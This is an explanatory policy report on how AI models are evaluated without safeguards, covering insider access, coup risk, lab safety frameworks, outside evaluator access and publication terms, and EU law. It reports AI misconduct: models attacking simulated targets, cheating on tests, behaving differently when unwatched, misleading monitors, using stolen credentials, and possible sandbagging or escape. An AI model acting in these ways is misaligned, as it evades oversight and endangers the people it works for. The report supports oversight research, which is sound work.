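Simulation works better for measuring what a model is willing to do than what it is able to do. When an AI model invents a server's replies, the test can't show whether an attack would work on the real server. When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, it made the technical steps easy so that the result would reflect willingness. None of its production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs.

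Even willingness is hard to measure in a simulation, because models often detect that the situation isn't real. In another of Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Because the model was right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

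The results are still worrying because a model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real could be mistaken and do real damage. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had described the real internet as a simulation.

Tests of what a model can do need real software to attack, but testers can usually keep that software on a closed network. Tests of how a model behaves need a believable outside world, which testers can simulate. The case for a live internet connection is strongest for the few tests that need both.

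### Monitoring errors and suspicious models

Monitors sometimes miss the behaviour they should catch. Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's mistaken reasoning about its surroundings misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the records, leaving the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

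This result is compatible with OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Written reasoning often reveals an intention that the actions alone wouldn't, but it can also contain a persuasive mistake. Testers would do better to use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that judges only the actions. Using both matters more with Astra, which OpenAI found harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

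A false alarm that stops a test run leaves a gap in the data. OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In an ordinary product, the user can sometimes correct the mistake. For example, one monitor OpenAI developed for long tasks pauses the session and lets the user continue if the alarm was false.

If a monitor's false alarms end 3 of 100 runs and the tester counts them as failures, the score falls by at most three percentage points. The effect could be larger on the longest tasks, which give the monitor more chances to make a mistake and are often the most informative about a strong model. A tester can reduce this error by reviewing the alerts, repeating the affected runs and reporting how many there were.

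A model may also behave differently if it suspects someone is watching. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model admitted possible harm more readily after being told that no outside observer would see its answers. Like awareness of a test, such suspicion could distort measurements of ability and conduct.

Turning off a silent monitor would do little to solve this, because the model usually can't tell whether one is running. Its suspicion more likely comes from its training or from something artificial in the scenario. But a monitor that visibly blocks an action gives the model direct evidence that it is being monitored, and the model may act differently for the rest of the run. Anthropic's escape classifier avoids this by ending the task at the first block.

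## Who inside a company may use these models?

Isolation and monitoring limit what a model can do on its own during a test, but a company must also decide which staff may use the model. A helpful-only model will give an employee dangerous help that the public version would refuse, such as advice on making a biological weapon. It will give the same help to a hacker or AI agent that has stolen the employee's login. Agents used other people's credentials in several of the 2026 incidents.

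An attacker can use a jailbreak to get similar help from the public version, but has to find one first and may get worse answers or lose the account. Someone with a helpful-only model has none of these problems, and the model may be months ahead of any public model.

Logins, approvals and logs can do a lot to stop a junior employee or a thief, but much less to stop a chief executive, who can order someone to change them.

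### Sole access and the risk of a coup

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, and focuses mainly on senior leaders. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, officials and other staff, who can refuse to help. The report argues that an AI system that surpassed the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy could replace many of them. The danger arises when a few people have a far stronger system than anybody else, because rival groups could keep each other in check if everyone had one.

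Forethought expects access to narrow inside companies as well as between them. In 2025, many employees could use helpful-only models. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict access to them. A chief executive could demand an exemption from the restrictions and from monitoring, arguing that these slow down work or create legal liability. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a company may need few human researchers, which could leave only its leaders with access to the best models. Those leaders might hide how capable the models were, for instance by having them deliberately underperform in tests.

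This is a forecast about AI far more capable than the models of 2025. Forethought supports it with invented scenarios and the history of coups, not with cases of staff misusing a helpful-only model. An obvious objection is that a leader powerful enough to stage a coup could also remove any safeguard against one. Forethought accepts this possibility, but thinks many people would try to seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity. Even a removable safeguard might therefore prevent some attempts, especially if removing it would alarm other powerful people.

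Forethought suggests that companies allow access to models without guardrails only through an interface that logs and monitors all use, or require several people to approve access. A more fundamental option is not to train such models. The controls have to work against even the company's most senior staff, and a red team should test them by trying to get unauthorised access. Forethought admits that many of these measures could slow research or create legal risks. It wants more work on low-friction versions, because leaders will find it harder to justify removing them.

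Limiting the number of users reduces one of the two dangers but increases the other. Each additional user is another person who might misuse the model or lose a password, but Forethought worries about restricting access to very few people. It recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several independent parties, such as auditors and government institutes, and letting trusted outsiders at least monitor the use of any capability the company doesn't share. A company could address both dangers by having few users and many reviewers, provided that the users can't choose the reviewers or edit the logs.

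The Effective Altruism Forum essay *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* applies the argument to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. Keeping a dangerous model from the public reduces misuse, but it also lets a few private actors decide who can use it and who can prepare defences against it.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). It asked which safeguards they require for "broad" internal deployment, when many teams use a model for normal work. One option was to restrict helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and to limit how long they have access. Another was to log all of the model's inputs and outputs and keep the logs for at least 30 days.

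The table combines the answers from both 2025 editions with those in the newest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Summer 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Referred to its safety framework | Referred to its safety framework | Referred to its answer on cybersecurity and monitoring |
| Anthropic | No answer | Said its safeguards vary by case | Said its safeguards vary by case |
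| Google DeepMind | No answer | Left the question blank | No answer published |
| Meta | No answer | No answer | No answer published |
| xAI | Logging only | Helpful-only limit, but not logging | Did not take part |
| Z.ai | Both | Both | Logging, but not the helpful-only limit |

No company confirmed both safeguards in the 2026 edition. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, had confirmed both twice in 2025. In 2026 it no longer selected the limit on helpful-only models, though it reported live monitoring and analysis of all internal use. xAI first reported logging but not the limit, then months later reported the limit but not logging. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 survey, it also said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. It is unclear whether these companies' answers changed because their rules did or because a different person filled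 in the form.

OpenAI didn't say in any of the three editions who may use a helpful-only model. In its 2025 answers, it cited a rule for models at the Critical level, the highest in its framework, and said it had no such models. In its 2026 answer, it described a system that monitors all its standard internal coding agents. It also said that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before such deployment.

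Anthropic called its approach "nuanced" and said that each safeguard depends on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use. This description may well be accurate, but it leaves out whether an employee needs approval to use a helpful-only model.

A missing answer doesn't show that all staff have access. The Future of Life Institute's survey counted a model as being in "development access", not broad deployment, if only the teams testing or developing it could use it, and many helpful-only models probably fall into that group. One answer option also combined two rules, a required research reason and a time limit, so a company with only the first rule couldn't accurately select it.

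All these answers are based on the companies' own statements. The institute graded companies using public documents and survey responses, which can't show whether staff follow a rule.

The 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June, before the summer's incidents. OpenAI's later rule on monitoring Astra-class models that use tools should catch an employee who directs a helpful-only version of Astra to attack a network. The rule doesn't clearly cover an employee who asks the same model about a pathogen in an ordinary chat, and the public again has only OpenAI's description.

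### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out when a model needs more protection. All four frameworks address internal use, but mostly because the model itself might misbehave.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals most directly with malicious staff. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, developers show that even insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers should consider "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces", a description that fits a helpful-only model. They would probably need an internal usage policy and controls strong enough to stop anyone getting around it, "up to and including the company's CEO".

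This recommendation is close to what Forethought wanted, but it is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Logs can deter misuse and help investigators, but an employee could receive dangerous instructions before anyone reads the logs. Anthropic also plans to publish its progress, subject to review by at least one independent outside expert. The review could provide better evidence than a survey answer if the reviewer can check who used which version of a model.

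OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), has two main capability levels. A model at the High level needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. Under these clauses, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon would need protection against misuse before release, but only security controls during development.

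Cybersecurity is an exception because a High rating there also triggers safeguards for large-scale internal use, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's examples include an AI monitor, human approval of the model's actions and a log that nobody can edit. OpenAI told the institute that internal use matters at this level because a model with such skills might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research, "not because of misuse". The safeguards could also expose a dishonest employee.

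Under Google DeepMind's current framework, version 3.1 from April 2026, the company assesses high-risk internal uses of a model once the model becomes good enough at acting covertly and understanding its own situation. If the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the most open about research versions. It says risk assessments typically use a version of the model from before safety mitigations are applied. If the model reaches Meta's High risk level, the company tightens access to the weights. At the Critical level, it continues development only if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta also plans to regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and to give authorities a summary where appropriate.

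Restricting access to the weights only partly prevents insider misuse, because an employee can query a model through an internal tool without having the weights. Meta also acknowledges that very strict limits on access to the weights are incompatible with active development, when more people need to work with the model. At the Critical level, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk oversees the access controls, so they depend on the kind of senior insider that Forethought wants others to be able to check.

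| Company | What triggers safeguards for internal use | Main concern | Research versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research | Insiders and misaligned models | Covered indirectly, as less restricted internal tools |
| OpenAI | High cybersecurity capability, or any Critical capability | Misaligned models at the High level | Not singled out in the clauses on internal use |
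| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Misaligned models | Not singled out in the clause on internal use |
| Meta | High capability for weight access; Critical for development | Theft, tampering and catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Named as the version used in risk tests |

In all four frameworks, these triggers depend mainly on what the model can do rather than on whether it will refuse. That makes sense for deciding how much protection a model needs overall. But it means that removing a model's refusals, which makes misuse much easier, doesn't by itself trigger stricter rules on who may use the model.

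### A new version for each test

A participant in an Alignment Forum discussion of the Forethought report *AI-enabled coups* suggested that, if a helpful-only model is dangerous to keep, a company could make one when a test requires it and delete it afterwards. The participant argued that companies could train models that are very useful internally without being helpful-only. The one-sentence suggestion gives no estimate of the cost.

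A company can roughly measure exposure by multiplying the number of people who can use the model by the number of days they can use it. A hypothetical company that runs four 15-day tests a year, each with eight testers, would have 480 person-days of exposure a year.

| Arrangement | People with access | Days per year | Person-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent model, wide access | 40 | 365 | 14,600 |
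| Permanent model, testers only | 8 | 365 | 2,920 |
| Permanent model, testers only during tests | 8 | 60 | 480 |
| New version for each test, then deleted | 8 | 60 | 480 |

Making model versions for tests and deleting them afterward reduces exposure by a factor of about 30 compared with wide access. Time-limited access to a permanent model reduces it just as much, without retraining. But deletion also adds protection between tests, when a thief or an administrator could otherwise copy the stored model or restore someone's access to it.

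Deleting the helpful-only version may add little protection, because a thief who stole the ordinary version could still make a helpful-only one, as Zhao and Dong did with open-weight models. Deletion would keep the thief from getting one ready-made, which matters most if the thief lacks the skill or computing power to make it.

The training probably costs little compared with building the original model, since Zhao and Dong managed it outside the leading companies. Checking each new version may be the larger burden, because the company has to confirm that the model no longer refuses and that the extra training hasn't weakened the abilities under test. If this took five days each time, the checks for the four tests in the example would take 20 days a year. A company could accept a five-day delay before a long uplift trial, but the same delay could be serious when it wants to retest a model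 just before launch.

Deletion also makes it harder to repeat a disputed test. The company could keep the training data and settings and rebuild the model, but the new copy might not behave identically. Deletion affects red-teamers who need a baseline for scoring jailbreaks less, since they can save the unprotected model's answers as text before the company deletes the model.

Someone also has to make sure that every copy has been deleted, including backups and copies on testers' machines. Outsiders would usually have to take the company's word for this. A digital fingerprint, which Forethought recommends for detecting changes to a model, can confirm that a stored file hasn't changed, but it can't show whether someone has kept another copy.

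Deleting helpful-only models protects least against senior insiders, the people Forethought worries about most. Technical staff often retrain models for research, and retraining could produce a version without guardrails. An executive who can order a secret training run could make a helpful-only model, and would be the only person with one if the company had deleted all the others. Forethought has no complete solution and calls for more research. It suggests that companies allow research that could be misused, but log it and compare it with each person's official duties. It also suggests requiring more people to approve projects that use a lot of computing power.

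Deleting the model between tests is probably worth the delay for a company that tests only a few times a year. A company that tests almost continuously would gain little from deletion, because some version of the model would nearly always exist. It would do better to spend the effort on enforcing time limits and reviewing logs. Both companies still need to control who can start a training run.

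## What access do outside evaluators get, and on what terms?

Outside evaluators depend on a model's developer for access. The developer chooses which version they test and for how long, and its contract may restrict what they can publish. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked early on for a helpful-only version of a model alongside the normal one. In its early lessons from testing, UK AISI also suggested testing at several points in a model's life, such as when a model in training overtakes the previous best or when a developer gives a released model new tools. Evaluators have since asked for much more access, and researchers have tried to sort the requests into levels.

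### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator has. It combines these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
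|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including earlier snapshots and a helpful-only version; read its raw reasoning; switch classifiers on and off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, what the safeguards are and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Retrain it on the evaluator's own data; see the probability of each token; see how classifiers respond | Tool configurations and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
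| AL3 | Read and change its activations; retrain it with a custom objective; inspect the classifiers directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a model that is clearly more capable than the last, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

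Token probabilities are a good example of what deeper access adds. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read its answers needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer even once:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 95%

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can multiply them to calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer, using a single pass through the model. This works only for wordings the evaluator has thought of, and the model might express the same dangerous idea in thousands of other ways.

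Someone who analyses enough of the same numbers can also work out trade secrets, such as details of the model's size and design. Retraining access produces data and methods for getting around safeguards, which could help an attacker if the evaluator stored them carelessly. With full access to activations, a skilled person might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Even at the lowest level of access, a malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack.

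Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators reach it through an API. It can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the task requires, and record what they do. It can provide a supervised reading room for the most sensitive documents. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could eventually support deeper access without exposing the model, but they are still cumbersome for large computations.

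On this basis, Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies and AL3 more speculative. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### How risky is each kind of access?

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, produced a matrix that rates each kind of access for model theft, stolen logins, accidental leaks and several other dangers. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The matrix appears in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and the security industry. Google supported the project.

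In the matrix, querying a model has one high risk rating, for bypassing its safeguards. Permission to change a model's internals has four, for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, causing real-world harm, and keeping access after the work has ended. Every kind of access in the matrix carries some risk. Even someone who can only query a model can collect its answers and use them to train a copy.

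Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but put some kinds of access in different places.

| Kind of access | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt | AL1 | AL2 |
| Helpful-only model | AL1 | Not listed |
| Switching off classifiers | AL1 | Not listed separately; changing safety controls counts as write access, at AL2 or AL3 |
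| Retraining on the evaluator's data | AL2 | AL2 |
| Reading the weights | Not listed | AL3 |

The disagreement about classifiers matters most for testing without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues treat a switch that turns off a filter as basic equipment, while RUSI's matrix puts modifying a safety control in the riskiest kind of access. A company and an evaluator could agree on "AL1" and mean different things by it.

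Some of this arises because the papers discuss different kinds of change. RUSI's main worry about write access is an intruder who secretly alters the model that everyone uses. Evaluators don't alter that model when they turn off a filter for their own session or query a separate helpful-only copy.

But neither scheme deals well with helpful-only models, because both sort access mainly by how far an evaluator can inspect or modify the model's internals. Someone who queries a helpful-only model sees no weights or activations, so the access looks shallow, but the danger comes from what the model will answer. A stolen login for a helpful-only model could be far more useful to a would-be bomb-maker than a login that shows token probabilities for the public version. Companies would do better to assess separately how much an evaluator can learn about the model's design and how much harm the model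 would help its user do.

RUSI's ratings are more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. They are expert judgements, which the report describes as indicative, and many of the report's examples come from outside model testing.

### What evaluators have received

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When a company offers more access, it usually negotiates a separate, unpublished contract, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper describes four levels of confidence that an audit can provide and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

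| Evaluation | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, 2025, by several evaluators | Early snapshots and launch candidates | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025, by Apollo and the UK institute | Pre-release model | A week or less |
| Internal models of four companies, early 2026, by METR | Each company's most capable models, with raw reasoning | Four-week assessment window |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026, by Apollo | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for part of the test | Three days |

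The first row comes from OpenAI's answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), and the second from Charnock and colleagues. For Astra, Apollo Research examined deception and sabotage in six test environments and could read the model's reasoning on two of the three days.

Charnock and colleagues set 20 business days for their lowest level, AL1, a figure they took from the EU's code of practice. Three days is 15 percent of that, so an evaluator can have fairly deep access to a model and still get far less time than AL1 calls for. With only a few days, evaluators mostly have to run existing tests. They can't design new ones to follow up on a surprising result or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Extra documents also help less, because evaluators have little time to read them.

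Companies have a reasonable explanation for short tests. A model may change a lot in the last month before launch, so evaluators who start early might examine a version that the public never gets. Long tests also take up staff time and can delay a release. Deeper access, such as to token probabilities, can partly make up for the lack of time, but evaluators still need days to investigate something unexpected.

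Evaluators have had access to versions without safeguards more often than readers might infer from these figures. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that evaluators in cybersecurity and biology had tested its models with and without safety mitigations. METR also had a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol. By default, though, OpenAI provides models that are ready for the public, and it offers helpful-only versions only where it thinks an evaluation needs them.

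METR got unusually broad access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied whether AI agents might act against the companies that use them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Readers can't check the redacted material, but such a statement makes it harder for a company to hide an inconvenient finding.

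As part of that project, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. He had to imagine he was an evil version of Claude and work out how to start an unauthorised AI deployment without getting caught. The answer depends on the company's monitoring and internal permissions, so testing the model alone could not have revealed it.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

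OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025. They allow an evaluator to use its results for non-commercial research and academic publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the work and approved it in writing. The excerpts set no deadline for a decision and don't limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse.

Another clause treats the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with anything the evaluator discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the proposed date of publication. For an ordinary pre-release test, this restriction can end when the model launches.

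Results from a helpful-only model may stay confidential indefinitely. The definition covers individual versions and snapshots, and OpenAI has no reason to release a helpful-only version to the public. Evaluators would therefore need OpenAI's express permission to publish the results, even if millions of people were already using the ordinary version. The contracts thus give OpenAI the most control over the tests that best show what its models could do if misused.

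One excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, ends confidentiality after two years for information that isn't a trade secret. That is too late to inform decisions about a current model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later.

OpenAI says it needs confidentiality agreements to share non-public information with evaluators, and that it reviews their publications to protect that information and correct factual errors. These are sensible aims, especially for tests of dangerous abilities, where a transcript might contain instructions that would help an attacker. But a company can remove a dangerous passage or correct a mistake without having the right to block the whole report.

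The approval requirement hasn't kept every unwelcome result from the public. METR reported that Sol had cheated too much for a reliable measurement. OpenAI also points to published reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that it had reviewed beforehand. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI rejected other reports, or whether evaluators toned some down because they expected OpenAI to reject them. According to the excerpts, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator might not be free to explain the restrictions it worked under.

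Money is only part of the problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in cash or by covering the cost of using the models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some evaluators decline payment, but even an unpaid evaluator usually wants to test the next model, which gives it a reason to avoid a bitter dispute over the current one. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

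In September 2026, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly follow a similar practice with software flaws, and it makes sense for a jailbreak that anyone could copy. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that publication wouldn't make more dangerous, such as a model's tendency to deceive its users.

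Apollo Research describes a possible compromise, in which an evaluator examines sensitive material and publishes only its conclusion. This could protect a company's secrets while giving the public an independent judgement. But readers would have to trust an evaluator whose evidence they can't inspect, so the arrangement works best if the evaluator is free to publish a negative conclusion.

### Evaluators inside the company

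An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems and staff, but is employed by an outside organisation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. Its central example is the attack on Hugging Face, which a pre-launch test of the finished model could not have caught.

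Apollo points out that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It also raises the dangers of internal deployment and models' growing awareness of tests.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports this argument. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, so an outsider testing the next public release would probably never have seen that model. But OpenAI's own staff had all the access that Apollo is asking for, and they still let a test continue after an alert. An embedded evaluator who saw the same alert would also have needed a way to report it to someone with the power to stop the test.

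GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, calls for both access and clear ways to escalate concerns. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments should cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. GovAI also expects embedding assessors to be more secure than giving them the same depth of access remotely, because sensitive material can stay within the company's systems.

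Leading AI companies committed to the idea that same month. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes their promise of "employee-like access" but warns that this access could achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings don't influence decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators test a company's specific safety claims and report publicly whether they hold up.

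On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which specialises in understanding the inner workings of models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. They also want to know whether training encourages this and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will work under "scoped rules of access", but it may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential.

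Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff were due to start a six-week assessment in early December of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. The terms allow them to use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI has, and to read the models' raw reasoning. They also get to see selected tests, documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments, and a large number of records from earlier training and test runs.

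Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It has to ask OpenAI if it wants to see more, and OpenAI decides. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides the devices and office space.

Transluce controls what its report says, which is a clear improvement on the terms in the contract excerpts from 2025. OpenAI can still ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The bigger restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack were at OpenAI today, an evaluator under these terms could discover that it tends to break out of tests but would not be allowed to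 tell the public.

The finding would still reach somebody with authority, because Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to the committee. Transluce will also publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Refusals were not visible under the older contracts.

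Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access on 12 September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling separate commitments, the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but suspects the company is retreating from Altman's stronger promise. The pilots may still lead to something closer to the access Altman pledged, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

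Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press.

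Evaluators who work inside a company don't necessarily get access to a model without safeguards. Transluce's published terms don't mention helpful-only models, and its study of alignment tests may not need one. But working on-site would suit such a model, because evaluators could use it on the company's devices and leave the dangerous answers there.

### Leaks, theft and weak security

The closest thing to a worst case came in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues use this leak as their example of accidental exposure. The leak is a strong argument against handing over weights, but a much weaker one against letting evaluators query a model on the company's servers, where they have no file to copy.

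With remote access to a helpful-only model, the more likely problems are a stolen password, an account left open after the test, or a badly protected folder of dangerous answers. Security specialists know how to deal with all of these. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls such as hardware security keys, passwords that expire automatically, staff screening, and rules for storing transcripts. They also want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access, and to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours if they discover a dangerous ability.

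Most of RUSI's controls protect the model from people, but in the 2026 incidents at Irregular and the UK institute, the danger came from the models. An evaluator could satisfy these controls and still run an unsafe hacking test, so a security assessment for evaluators who work with AI agents should also cover containment and live monitoring.

A government institute or a well-funded company can hire staff to meet strict security requirements, but a university group with a good idea for a test may not be able to. If only a few organisations can meet the requirements, AI companies will keep hearing from the same people, who will probably miss the same problems. Embedded access reduces this burden because the AI company supplies the secure equipment, but it also makes the evaluators more dependent on that company.

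Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions hidden from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Otherwise the developer could train its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the test would no longer measure anything useful. OpenAI has sometimes agreed not to retain evaluators' data for this or similar reasons.

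Keeping tests private from the company conflicts with the security advice from Hurel and colleagues, who want sessions logged and reviewed to catch misuse. A company that logs everything an evaluator does with a helpful-only model sees the test, but without logs a dishonest evaluator could get help with a weapon and leave no record of it. A third party could hold the logs and release them only if there were signs of abuse, but somebody would have to read them to find those signs.

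Apollo argues that independent evaluators can build up rare expertise by studying many developers' models, and that no single company would pay for this expertise. Charnock and colleagues warn that the same evaluators could unintentionally pass one company's secrets to its rivals. Separate teams for competing companies would reduce that risk but lose some of the shared expertise.

### Who decides which outsiders qualify?

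At present, the company that develops a model mostly decides who gets access. OpenAI chose its four embedded evaluators and can reject individual members of Transluce's team. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity of security researchers before giving them more permissive models, but Hurel and colleagues note that the programme doesn't cover other kinds of testing. They recommend vetting third parties and treat this as the joint responsibility of developers and evaluators, which leaves open who makes the final decision.

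A company needs some control over who tests its model, because it will suffer if an evaluator leaks the model. But a company that can exclude anyone for any reason can also avoid its harshest critics, and outsiders wouldn't know whether it had turned an evaluator away because of weak security or an embarrassing report.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with different tiers and specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. An AI company could then choose among accredited auditors, as it does with accountants, but couldn't set the requirements for accreditation.

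Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might seek accreditation, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in the rules. Established evaluators could write requirements that keep out new ones. Accreditation for specialist work in biology or cybersecurity would also need different checks from a general licence. Evaluators should be allowed to test whether a helpful-only model assists with pathogens only if they can handle dangerous answers securely and have expertise in biology, neither of which an ordinary audit of a company's paperwork would require.

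## How does the law treat testing without safeguards?

AI companies and evaluators agree on terms in private contracts, but legislators have also begun to write rules for the most advanced models. The laws below affect testing without safeguards mainly through duties to assess risks and report accidents, and it is often unclear whether those duties apply before a model's release. None of the laws specifies which safeguards a company may switch off for a test. The European Union has the most detailed rules and the first serious dispute about their scope.

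### The EU's exclusions for research and testing

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company is based outside the EU (current wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies with the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

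Several provisions exempt research from the Act. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer makes and uses only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before release.

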